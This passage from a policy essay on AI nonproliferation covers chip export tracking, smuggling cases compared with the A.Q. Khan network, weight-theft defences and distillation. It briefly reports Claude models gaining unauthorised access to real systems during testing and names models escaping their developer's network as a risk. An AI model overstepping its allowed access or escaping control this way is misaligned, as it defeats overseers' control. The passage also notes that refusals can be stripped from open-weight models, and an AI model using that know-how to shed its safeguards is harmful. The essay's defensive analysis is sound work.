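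The amendment also exempts chips inside the United States and hardware not designed or marketed for datacentres. Those exemptions make sense for a law about smuggling to China, since a Chinese developer would need an implausible number of gaming cards to train a leading model. But a single graphics card can be enough to remove the refusals from a fairly large open-weight model, and the law would not cover a group in the United States with a few such cards.

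Tracking is most useful against a buyer who needs thousands of chips in a country barred from receiving them and has to keep replacing them. That describes a Chinese AI company that can't get enough chips legally, and it would also describe North Korea or Iran if either tried to train a powerful model of its own. The rules for China would therefore provide real protection against pariah states with little extra effort. The protection would be weaker if North Korea got its chips from a Chinese company that had bought them legally, because the United States would then depend on China's controls.

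The record of buyers may be the most useful part of the system against a small terrorist group. A reseller that must name its customer has a reason to ask who is behind a new front company. If an attack follows, investigators can trace the hardware to whoever sold it, and that prospect could also make resellers more careful. But the record is optional in the June amendment and would cover only exported chips.

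### Renting instead of buying

Chip tracking also does not stop a group from renting chips from a cloud provider, and renting is cheap. If one chip costs $3 an hour, renting 24 chips for ten hours would cost $720.

Several of the American measures rely on reputable cloud providers to keep track of chips. The June amendment lets an American company vouch for chips it still owns and operates abroad. The version of the AI Overwatch Act that Khawam describes would exempt trusted American providers from some licensing rules if they kept ownership and control of their chips. Both measures reduce the risk that chips will disappear from a datacentre, but a provider can account for every chip while knowing little about who rents them.

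Checks on cloud customers would help more. A provider can verify a customer's identity, refuse anonymous payment and look into sudden requests for large numbers of chips. These checks would work quite well against a Chinese company or a pariah state that wanted to rent thousands of chips for months, because few customers do that and the provider could investigate each one. The January 2026 rule moves toward such checks by making exporters certify that Chinese buyers of the H200 check who uses the chips. But the rule is meant to keep the Chinese military from using them, and it relies on Chinese companies to do the checking.

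A ten-hour rental of three servers looks like thousands of others. The provider may see only a company name and a payment card, and a criminal can steal both. It may also be unable to see which model the customer is running, because some of the security features that Hendrycks and colleagues want to adapt for tracking were designed to hide a customer's work even from the cloud provider. Identity checks would still stop careless attackers and give investigators a trail, but a careful group could try a provider in a country that doesn't require such checks.

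## The A.Q. Khan network and the smuggling of AI chips

Smugglers have evaded export licensing and customs checks even for nuclear technology, which is much more dangerous than AI chips. The Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan sold it to Iran, North Korea and Libya, and about sixteen years passed between his first big sale and the seizure that exposed him. American prosecutors now describe schemes to move AI servers to China that use several of the same methods, though the goods and customers are very different.

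### From buying centrifuges to selling them

In 1972 Khan joined an Amsterdam laboratory that worked for Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium for power stations. Urenco used gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that push the heavier uranium-238 towards the wall and leave the gas near the centre richer in uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so a plant needs thousands of them connected together. Khan helped translate some of the secret designs.

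Khan returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with copies of the designs and knowledge of who made the parts. According to openDemocracy, he then built a procurement network for Pakistan's own bomb, mainly out of European businessmen who were happy to profit. Later he used the same contacts to sell to other countries. In 1987, in a Dubai hotel room, Iranian officials paid around $3 million for a set of designs.

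Iran tried to use the designs to buy parts for itself. In 1994 and 1995 the network sent it two containers of P1 centrifuges, an older type that Pakistan was replacing with the more advanced P2. Khan's help let Iran skip many difficult research steps. When international inspectors first saw Iran's centrifuges in February 2003, they recognised the Dutch design.

Less is publicly known about Khan's dealings with North Korea. Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's president when the network collapsed, later wrote that Khan had sent the North Koreans nearly two dozen centrifuges. Many analysts suspect that North Korea paid partly in missile technology, which Pakistan has denied.

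Libya placed the largest order, for a complete enrichment plant. According to a Malaysian police report summarised by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, Khan and his deputy, Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, met two Libyans in Istanbul in 1997, and more meetings followed in Casablanca and Dubai. The network also supplied Libya with uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin, and a design for a nuclear weapon.

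### How the network filled the Libyan order

The plant was to have 10,000 centrifuges. *AQ Khan Redux*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, estimates that Khan had to buy or make about a million parts for it, or roughly 100 per machine. He spread the work across several countries, which meant that few suppliers had to see the whole project.

Many of the parts came from a Malaysian factory, Scomi Precision Engineering, which also made components for cars and the oil and gas industry. Its parent company told The Washington Times (2004) that Tahir had arranged a $3.4 million contract for "14 semi-finished components". The customer on paper was Gulf Technical Industries, a Dubai company that never told Scomi what the parts were for. A Scomi spokeswoman said that exporting them required only routine customs procedures.

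The Malaysian police cleared Scomi after finding that the components could not form a complete centrifuge on their own, according to their report on the website Iran Watch. But the network never needed Scomi to make one. Its buyers arranged hundreds of tonnes of partly machined aluminium for workshops in Malaysia and Switzerland, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* (2010). The Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* describes a South African branch that built a system to operate an array of 1,000 centrifuges.

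Dubai connected these branches. Goods arrived there from one country and left for another with new papers, so the original exporter could truthfully declare a sale to the United Arab Emirates. The network also digitized many of its drawings, so associates in different countries could use them without waiting for a courier.

### The BBC China

By 2000 American intelligence had at least partly penetrated the network. The CIA had access to the Malaysian factory, where a Swiss engineer, Urs Tinner, oversaw production. In August 2003 workers loaded five containers of centrifuge parts onto a ship in Malaysia. Sanger and Bonner report in The New York Times that spy satellites followed the shipment to Dubai, where someone relabelled it "used machinery" and moved it to a German-owned ship, the BBC China.

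The ship passed through the Suez Canal on its way to Libya, but American and Italian authorities diverted it to the Italian port of Taranto and removed the five containers on 4 October. In December, Libya renounced its nuclear weapons programme. The seizure probably hurried that decision but wasn't the only cause, because Libya had opened secret talks with Britain and the United States months earlier. Libya then gave inspectors documents and equipment that exposed much of the rest of the network.

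The factory had already sent three shipments before these containers. By waiting, the CIA had learned more about the suppliers and their customers, but it had also let more equipment through.

Politics protected Khan for even longer. During the 1980s the United States needed Pakistan's help to arm Afghan fighters against the Soviet Union, so it was reluctant to punish Pakistan for its nuclear programme. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had twice asked the Netherlands not to act against Khan because it wanted to keep watching him. Western governments were also looking mainly for equipment entering Pakistan, which made it easier to miss equipment leaving.

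It was also hard to separate Khan's private business from the Pakistani state. *A Letter Written by A.Q. Khan to His Wife*, dated 10 December 2003, describes fifteen years of nuclear cooperation with China, including 135 planeloads of equipment for a centrifuge plant there. Khan had a motive to implicate his government, since he expected it to turn on him. But Khan, a metallurgist, is unlikely to have arranged 135 military transport flights without official help.

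Khan confessed on television in February 2004, saying he had acted alone, and Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Khan spent about five years under house arrest. Courts in several countries convicted some of his associates, but many European suppliers had sold parts that no law clearly covered, and few people went to prison for long.

### The charges over Super Micro's servers

Super Micro Computer is a Californian company that builds AI servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged its co-founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, and two other men. Super Micro is not a defendant and the indictment doesn't name it, but the company has confirmed that the case concerns people associated with it.

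The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York describes the alleged scheme in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Liaw and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in Taiwan, had a Southeast Asian firm, "Company-1", order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States and sent them through Taiwan to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China, though nobody had a licence to do so.

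Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth of American-assembled servers reached China in about three weeks of April and May 2025 alone.

Orders on that scale worried Super Micro's own compliance staff, who put shipments on hold and began audits. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which covers the indictment in more detail, describes how Liaw and Chang allegedly defeated these checks by getting holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to suggest that Company-1 had enough datacentre space for everything it was buying.

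The defendants also allegedly staged thousands of nonworking replica servers in rented warehouses. Super Micro's auditors visited in August 2025, and the Commerce Department planned an inspection for December. Before the December inspection, surveillance cameras recorded Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker, and another man preparing the replicas. Prosecutors say the two men used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers so they could move them.

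On 8 December, prosecutors announced a superseding indictment, which replaces the earlier one and adds a fourth man, Shuwei "Sam" Shao. The Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) accuses him of using his companies as a front for Megaspeed, a Singapore-based datacentre company, and for customers in China. One of Shao's companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

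Prosecutors say Shao financed the purchase of servers for Megaspeed and its customers, some of whom had ties to the Chinese military, and coordinated their shipment to China. Megaspeed is not one of the three defendants in the new indictment. It has said it runs a lawful business and is conducting an internal inquiry.

Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the indictment and other news reports, gives the clearest example of how a blocked buyer might get around a refusal. Super Micro put a compliance hold on Megaspeed in about February 2025. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers for Shao, and told Sun that the real buyer was Megaspeed. If the allegation is true, the compliance staff were right to suspect Megaspeed, but the hold applied only to orders in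 its name.

Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own do-not-ship list that June. Oreskovic (2026), in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*, notes that the charges don't accuse Nvidia of direct involvement. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators in early December that diversion was hard to control because it probably happened at the level of a "customer's customer's customer". That is fair, but it also means a chipmaker's checks on its direct customers will miss a lot.

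The four men's positions now differ.

| Defendant | Role | Status on 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw | Co-founder of Super Micro, who has left its board | Pleaded not guilty, awaiting trial |
| Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang | Former manager in Taiwan | Fugitive |
| Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun | Contractor and broker | Pleaded guilty, awaiting sentence |
| Shuwei "Sam" Shao | Owner of several companies | Fugitive |

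Sun pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls. A judge will sentence him in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). His plea is strong evidence that somebody was smuggling servers, but it doesn't prove the case against the others. Super Micro says its current senior leaders knew nothing about the scheme.

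### The California case and the size of the trade

Federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of EarthMade Computer, a small technology company near Los Angeles, on 1 October 2026. The Department of Justice announced three charges against him in *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). Prosecutors allege that in 2023 and 2024 he and others bought restricted servers, sent them to Malaysia and Singapore with documents naming permitted users, and re-exported them to China.

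EarthMade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024, according to *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026). Shipping companies normally charge for moving servers and have little reason to buy them, so a bank could have noticed the payments even if the customs forms appeared to be in order.

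Kovar also reports an alleged order for 27 servers at about $7.6 million, or about $280,000 each. At that price, and assuming eight chips per server, $300 million would buy about 1,070 servers containing some 8,500 chips. The $510 million in the Super Micro case would buy about 14,500 chips, and the full $2.5 billion about 71,000. The last two figures are probably too high, because some of the Super Micro servers held newer and more expensive chips.

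Estimates of the whole trade are much rougher. In 2025, researchers at the Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because most of the evidence comes from sellers' claims, press investigations and detected schemes. Even the low end is more than 400 times the 24 chips that a small group would need to run a very large model.

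CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* describes a similar prosecution, in which three people were charged with conspiring from mid-2023 to send servers to China through Thailand.

### Comparing the two kinds of smuggling

| Step | Khan's network | Alleged chip schemes |
|---|---|---|
| Goods | Centrifuge parts that resembled ordinary engineering work | Finished servers that many legitimate businesses buy |
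| Buyer on paper | A trading company in Dubai | Companies in Southeast Asia and Japan |
| Route | Malaysia to Dubai, then Libya | Taiwan, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, then China |
| Disguise | New labels and false descriptions | Unmarked boxes, false records and replica servers |
| Real customer | Iran, North Korea and Libya | Companies in China, some allegedly with military ties |
| Time to exposure | About 16 years after the first big sale | Two to three years after the first alleged sales |

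Both the Khan network and AI chip smugglers put a respectable company between the seller and the real customer. This deception is easy because each exporter usually checks only the next buyer. Khan's front companies had to explain why they wanted unusual metal parts, but a datacentre company has an excellent reason to order thousands of servers.

Enforcement was weak for different reasons in the two cases. Malaysia didn't require Scomi to ask what its parts were for. The chip defendants faced explicit American rules, a compliance department and at least one government inspection, so the alleged failure was mainly in verification. Checking a serial number confirms only that the label is there. Switching on a random sample of servers would have exposed replicas quickly.

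American prosecutors have acted faster against chip smugglers than governments did against Khan, but speed matters more with chip smuggling because a developer can do a great deal with new chips in two years.

The Khan network and the chip smugglers differ most in their customers. Khan sold to states that wanted the bomb. The chip cases involve Chinese buyers, some with alleged military ties, but the 2025 proposal treats China as a great power rather than a rogue actor. The cases therefore show that chips get past the controls, and how many, but not that rogue actors are getting them.

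### Have pariah states obtained AI chips?

Iran, North Korea and terrorist groups are not named as buyers in any of the cases above, but this is only weak evidence that they have no advanced chips. Prosecutors tend to find schemes worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and a pariah state that wanted a few dozen servers could hide its order inside a much larger one.

There is some evidence of illegal computer sales to pariah states, but not of AI chip sales to them. *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers* (Gerut, 2026) notes that the company pleaded guilty in 2006 to breaking the American embargo on selling computer equipment to Iran and paid a $150,000 fine. The equipment was ordinary hardware, sold many years before AI chips mattered. A more recent example involves Russia, which is also heavily sanctioned but is not a small pariah. Indian trade records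 from 2024 list more than 1,000 Dell AI servers that a pharmaceutical company in India sent there.

North Korea would have little trouble paying for servers. One per cent of what its hackers took from Binance in October would buy more than 200 at the price in the California case. It would still have to find a seller and get the servers across the border, which it has decades of practice doing, and then keep them running.

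Khan built his network to import centrifuge equipment for Pakistan. Once Pakistan had most of what it needed, he used his contacts and front companies to sell surplus centrifuges abroad. Smugglers who now supply chips to China could likewise look for other buyers if Chinese demand fell, perhaps because Chinese factories caught up or Washington relaxed its export rules. Their used chips would be too old for a leading Chinese developer but good enough for North Korea. No public case shows this happening yet, and Beijing might stop it, since it would gain little from a better-armed neighbour.

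### Why stolen weights are more like blueprints

Officials could seize the centrifuge parts on the BBC China because the parts were in five containers on one ship. The network's digital files were harder to contain. Swiss investigators found centrifuge and weapon designs on computers belonging to the Tinner family, and in 2008 the IAEA warned that the electronic format made this information easier to use and spread. The Swiss government destroyed the copies it held, but nobody could be certain that these were the only ones.

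A thief can also copy a model's weights without removing the original, so the owner may not notice. A 1.4-terabyte file, large enough to hold the 2.8-trillion-parameter model discussed earlier, would take about three hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection and would not pass through customs.

Khan's customers still had much to do after they received a blueprint. Iran bought its first designs in 1987 and was still years from enriching uranium a decade later. Libya obtained designs, parts, uranium gas and advice, but never managed to run a working plant. Buyers went back to the network when they lacked a skill, and every purchase gave intelligence services another chance to notice the program.

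Stolen weights are as easy to copy as Khan's digital files, but they give the thief fewer such problems because they are closer to a finished machine than to a drawing of one. A competent engineer with three suitable servers can have the model running within days.

A stolen AI model becomes slightly less dangerous with age, unlike Khan's stolen designs, which dated from the 1970s and still served Iran thirty years later because the physics of enrichment hadn't changed. Newer models overtake the stolen one, and defenders can repair the software flaws it can exploit. Age reduces the biological threat much less, because a model that can troubleshoot virus production will be just as good at it in five years.

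### Lessons for suppliers, transit states and intelligence services

Super Micro's compliance staff seem to have asked sensible questions about the growth in orders and whether the customer had anywhere to put the servers. If the allegations are true, senior people in sales could still get a hold lifted or send the order through someone else. A supplier can make that harder by letting only the compliance department lift a hold, choosing auditors without the sales team's help, and applying each refusal to the people behind a company as well as to the company itself. Suppliers could also warn one another about refused customers, but competitors would need legal permission to share such information, and an honest customer would need a way to clear its name.

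Khan got his designs through his job at a Urenco contractor rather than by breaking in, so Urenco's secrecy was only as good as the contractor's. Developers of AI models have a similar problem with insiders. Protecting weights from employees and contractors takes different measures from checking customers.

Transit countries have the least reason to enforce another country's export rules, because they earn money from trade and the harm usually happens elsewhere. International pressure after Khan's exposure gave them somewhat more reason, including a UN Security Council resolution that obliges every state to control sensitive exports. Some transit states have begun to act on chips too. Singapore charged three men with fraud in early 2025 over servers they had allegedly misdescribed to suppliers, and that July Malaysia began requiring permits to export or transship American AI chips. A smuggler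 can move to another port, but each move takes time and requires new partners, some of whom may reveal the scheme.

Intelligence services must decide, as the CIA did in Malaysia, whether to stop a shipment or keep watching. With chips, there is often a good case for watching a little longer, because a developer needs a steady supply and letting one shipment through while identifying the financiers may prevent many later ones. Waiting was riskier with centrifuge parts, although a plant was useless until most of its million parts arrived. Stolen model weights need to be delivered only once, so a service that learns of a planned theft should stop it immediately, even if that means losing a source inside the network.

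## Protecting model weights from theft

A developer cannot revoke stolen model weights the way it can change a leaked password or close the account of a customer who breaks the rules. It can withdraw the model or improve its safeguards, but the thief's copy will keep working as before, and the thief can share it. Hendrycks and colleagues compare such a leak to publishing a "cookbook" for a bioweapon, which people could use indefinitely.

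*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, counts at least one irreversible leak of a model that was among the best of its time, and arguably two. It cites a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Meta had been giving its model to researchers who applied for it, and Mistral blamed an employee of an early customer. As far as is publicly known, neither leak involved a break-in at the developer.

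Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that companies could announce that their weights contain hidden backdoors, whether or not they do, so that a thief would be afraid to rely on a stolen copy. This might worry an army that planned to build the model into its command systems, but a terrorist asking it about virology on a private computer would have much less to fear.

### How weights can leave a company

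RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, from exploiting software flaws to armed break-ins, and finds that attackers have already used the vast majority of them against some real target. Strong protection against one kind of theft does little against the others, so a company has to defend against hackers, its own staff, people who might pressure them, and its suppliers.

The size of the weights helps against hackers. A leading model takes up terabytes, while its answers take up very little, so a company can restrict how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights. Suppose that a server produces 10,000 tokens (word fragments) a second, at about 4 bytes each, and that the hardware won't send data any faster than that. Copying a 1.4-terabyte model through the same connection would take:

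*1.4×10^12 ÷ 40,000 = 3.5×10^7 seconds, or about 405 days*

Without a limit on how fast data can leave the company's servers, a thief could copy the weights in about three hours. The limit has to apply to all the servers combined, because if each server had its own limit, a thief could take a different part of the file from each of 400 servers and finish in about a day. The limit hinders researchers, who often need to move weights, and it doesn't stop someone from walking out with a disk.

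Nearly all the experts RAND consulted worried about insiders. An employee might steal model weights for money or revenge, or out of a belief that everyone should have the technology. The last motive is the most dangerous for nonproliferation, because someone who holds that belief wants to publish the model, whereas a spy who sells it to one government has a reason to keep it secret.

In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding an audio recorder in a conference room. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), the criminal complaint alleges that the engineer had been near the room about half a dozen times in September without permission to use it. OpenAI found the recorder on 30 September and installed a camera, which filmed the engineer checking behind the television where the device had been. The company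 said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. The complaint doesn't explain what the recordings were for. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, according to a November report from the Chinese news site Ifeng.

A recorder in a meeting room would pick up research ideas. RAND considers these much harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. They would be much more useful to a pariah state training its own model than to a small terrorist group.

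AI agents working inside a company are a newer kind of insider. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) followed several incidents in which Claude models, tested without their cyber safeguards, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. None of the incidents involved weights, and the models hadn't broken out of Anthropic's network. But Anthropic now counts its own models hacking their way out of its systems, along with weight theft, among the risks it must defend against.

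Coercion can make even a loyal employee leak secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a researcher at an American company who visits family in a rival country, where officials demand confidential research before letting the researcher leave. Background checks do little to prevent this, because the researcher had no bad intentions when hired. A company is safer if no single employee can copy the weights, because there is then less to gain from threatening one.

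Suppliers caused two of Anthropic's known security failures in 2026. In April, a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public because of its hacking ability. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they had this access for several weeks, and could use Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic learned of the breach from an outside tip, contained it within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. The contractors could query the model but never had its weights, so revoking their access ended the problem.

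The second failure became public in late October, when Cathedral, a security start-up, reported that its AI agents had broken into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account based on reporting by The Washington Post, adds that Cathedral first spent several days trying and failing to break Anthropic's own software, then got in through commercial software Anthropic used for sales and administration. The agents reached meeting notes, salary details and internal messages about advanced models, but not model weights.

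Anthropic says its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral came forward, and that it cut off access the same day. It accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger and breaking the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum. It sells AI security tools, so it had a commercial interest in an alarming result. Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed the report for the Post, thought the problem was real and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

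Neither October incident is known to have exposed any weights. The failure of the direct attack suggests that Anthropic protects its own software much better than its payroll data. But records of what each employee works on and earns would help a spy decide whom to bribe or threaten.

### RAND's five security levels

Companies and their critics now mostly use terms from RAND's 2024 report to discuss the security of weights. RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level is based on the strongest attacker that a system could probably stop.

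| Level | Attack it should stop | Who might carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, or experienced hackers trying many targets at random |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic attempts | Skilled individuals, or capable groups making a moderate effort |
| SL3 | Attacks by crime syndicates or insiders | Well-resourced terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
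| SL4 | Routine operations by leading cyber powers | Many intelligence agencies and leading state-sponsored groups |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable institutions | The best state services, sparing no expense |

RAND also set a benchmark for each level, listing the minimum measures a system would need. SL2 mostly requires applying ordinary good practice thoroughly, and it isn't designed to stop insiders. At SL3, a company has to assume that the attacker already has some access. It reduces the number of people who can reach the weights, requires those who still can to work through software that resists copying, and protects the weights with two independent layers of security. Hardware limits on the flow of data first appear at SL4.

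SL3 means a company can stop terrorists and criminals, however good they become, but the benchmark is a list of measures based on what RAND's experts thought such attackers could do in 2024. Completing the list in 2026 might no longer be enough to meet the definition.

Hendrycks and colleagues ask for protection against terrorists and ideological insiders, which corresponds to SL3. Some of the "early measures" they recommend are much more basic, such as automatic screen locks and multi-factor authentication, which RAND puts at SL1. They also ask for insider-threat programmes, layered defences and mandatory tests by friendly hackers. They want governments to let companies vet job applicants more thoroughly and to tell them what spy agencies know about hackers' tactics. More controversially, they want companies and governments to share information about fired employees judged to be a high security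 risk. A wrong judgement could then follow a person from one company to the next.

### What the companies have reached

In May 2025 Anthropic adopted stronger security for the release of Claude Opus 4, under a standard it called ASL-3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists the standard's two aims as protecting the weights from theft and preventing misuse. Despite the similar name, ASL-3 doesn't match RAND's SL3. Anthropic's policy excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the threats the standard covered, meaning people who had lasting access to systems that process weights or could request temporary access. The number of people in this group depends partly on how one counts staff at the cloud companies that run the machines.

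*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a critical review from 2025, points out that Anthropic added this exclusion just before it had to meet the standard, presumably because it couldn't meet the old one. This gap is awkward for the 2025 proposal because an ideological employee with access to the weights is exactly the kind of insider it calls on companies to stop.

The same review reports that Google DeepMind said it had reached SL2. The author found this claim believable but the level inadequate. OpenAI said it had reduced the risks sufficiently but did not say which attackers it could stop, and the author guessed that its security was slightly above SL2. Only Anthropic said it wanted to eventually protect weights against states, and the author doubted that it would manage this in time. DeepMind planned to go no higher than SL4, and to reach that level only for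 AI that could fully automate AI research.

By 2026 outside estimates were somewhat higher. *Closing the AI Security Gap* judges the leading companies to be broadly at SL3, and so not secure against states. If this is right, they are at about the level Hendrycks and colleagues asked for. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, notes that companies don't publicly state their levels and that some weights are still stored on developers' own laptops. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lacked independent audits.

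Anthropic has given the most detail about what it changed. In early April 2026 it concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced thieves. It reduced how many people and automated accounts had standing access to weights, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. About 150 product engineers moved temporarily to security, reliability and privacy work, and most teams had met their targets by early summer. These are the right kinds of measures for SL3, but Anthropic's account doesn't show that they would stop an SL3 attacker.

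### Terrorist-proof but not superpower-proof

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend leaving model weights vulnerable to the most capable foreign spies, which is unusual for a national security strategy. They don't want companies to make theft easy for China or Russia, but they think the drawbacks of full protection against such states would outweigh the benefits, and they give three reasons.

Closing every route that a top intelligence service could use to steal model weights might take years of extreme effort, during which a country's AI companies would fall behind. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 attempt to specify that level of protection, gives some idea of the difficulty, since it assumes attackers with expertise years ahead of anything publicly known.

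Strict security could also drive away foreign researchers. Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of the researchers at most American AI companies, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, and many others would struggle to get a security clearance. Removing them would send skilled people to rival countries, and those who remain might have to move to an isolated site. Rules about nationality can also affect people they don't target. In a June 2026 dispute, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models, and Anthropic complied by disabling the models for all customers, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026).

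They also think such secrecy would raise the risk of escalation under MAIM. They don't explain why, but their reasoning is probably that a rival who can see into a project, or steal from it, has less reason to fear a surprise. If the company moved its staff to a guarded desert compound and the rival's spies lost sight of the project, the rival might assume the worst and sabotage it.

Hendrycks and colleagues regard public release of model weights as possibly a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower. A superpower that steals a model able to help make bioweapons probably won't use it for that, but if the weights become public, anyone can use them for that purpose.

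That comparison assumes that the rival keeps stolen weights to itself. RAND notes that several American intelligence agencies have suffered severe breaches. In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the National Security Agency. Within weeks of its publication, one of these tools was used in WannaCry, a May 2017 attack that disrupted British hospitals and that the American and British governments linked to North Korea. Stolen weights could spread in the same way, and each state that steals a copy adds another place from which they can leak.

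A state might also share a model with an ally on purpose. Lieber and Press expect the fear of being traced to stop states from giving terrorists nuclear weapons, but that fear would be weaker with AI models, because a developer could recognise its own weights on a terrorist's computer without learning which of several thieves had supplied them.

North Korea is an even more direct problem for the proposal. Hendrycks and colleagues count small pariah states as rogue actors, but they base their security standard on the threat from terrorists and insiders. RAND cites estimates that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations, far more than any terrorist group could. Stopping an attacker that capable probably requires SL4. A company that met the proposal's standard could therefore still lose its weights to North Korea, one of the countries the proposal is meant to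 keep them from.

SL4 may also be easier to adopt than the argument about superpowers suggests. The most serious drawbacks that Hendrycks and colleagues describe come from vetting, replacing and relocating staff. Limits on outgoing data, isolated storage and rules that require several people to approve access apply to employees regardless of nationality. These measures slow research, but they don't drive Chinese scientists abroad. A company could adopt the parts of SL4 that protect against hackers and leave out those that place a large share of its researchers under suspicion. It would still be vulnerable to a state that coerced or recruited enough of the right employees.

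### A standard that keeps rising

AI is also changing what a terrorist group can do. RAND judged that eight of its 38 routes to stealing model weights were feasible for states but not for attackers at SL3 or below. Some routes are out of reach because they require skill, which AI can supply. In AISI's tests, a model broke into a hardened simulated network for a median cost of $168, which suggests how cheap that skill may become.

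Tests on government systems suggest the same. Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the NSA, said in June 2026 that an AI tool had broken into almost all of America's classified systems, "not in weeks but in hours". An American official told the Associated Press that an Anthropic model had found vulnerabilities in classified systems. The NSA declined to comment, and an authorised test may have given the model access that a terrorist would lack. Still, the government built these systems to keep out foreign spies. More than 100 security experts wrote to the administration that Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", so keeping one company's model away from attackers won't solve the problem.

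Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026), which covers real misuse of its models, argues that the greater danger is that attackers can work faster, against more targets and with fewer people. This matters for a company with hundreds of suppliers, because a small group of attackers could never have examined them all by hand.

Even with a good hacking model, terrorists still lack a state's agents inside foreign companies, its police force to detain a visiting researcher and its army to seize a datacentre. AI also helps defenders. OpenAI used its own models to work out where the hidden recorder had come from, and Anthropic uses its models to look for weaknesses in the isolated environments where it tests them. The hacking defences needed to be "terrorist-proof" are therefore moving towards SL4, but the defences needed against spies and soldiers have hardly changed. A company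 would need to retest itself against the best available models every few months, because passing in April is little evidence that it would pass in November.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

Someone who can't get a strong model's weights may still be able to copy some of its abilities through distillation. They would send the model many questions, record its answers and train another model to produce similar ones.

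Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, can be cheap compared with original research. If a company charges $25 per million tokens, a million answers of 2,000 tokens each cost $50,000. The copier also needs a reasonably good model to start from and enough chips and expertise to train it. RAND includes distillation among its 38 routes of attack and recommends limiting how much one user can ask, but a copier can spread the questions over many accounts.

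On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Two days later Anthropic made similar accusations against Moonshot and DeepSeek, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. Distillation is common and isn't itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use, and Chinese officials have reportedly defended it as a standard technique. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) quotes an American official who considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several.

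A terrorist group is unlikely to distil a leading model itself, but it could benefit from others' distillation because several of the accused companies publish their models' weights. Anyone who downloads those weights can then get some of the ability of a well-guarded American model, even though nobody stole that model's weights. A distilled model learns mainly from the original model's answers, so a closed model that refuses questions about pathogens passes on less of that knowledge directly. It may still pass on general skill at reasoning and programming, which attackers can also use.

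### Keeping dangerous results secret

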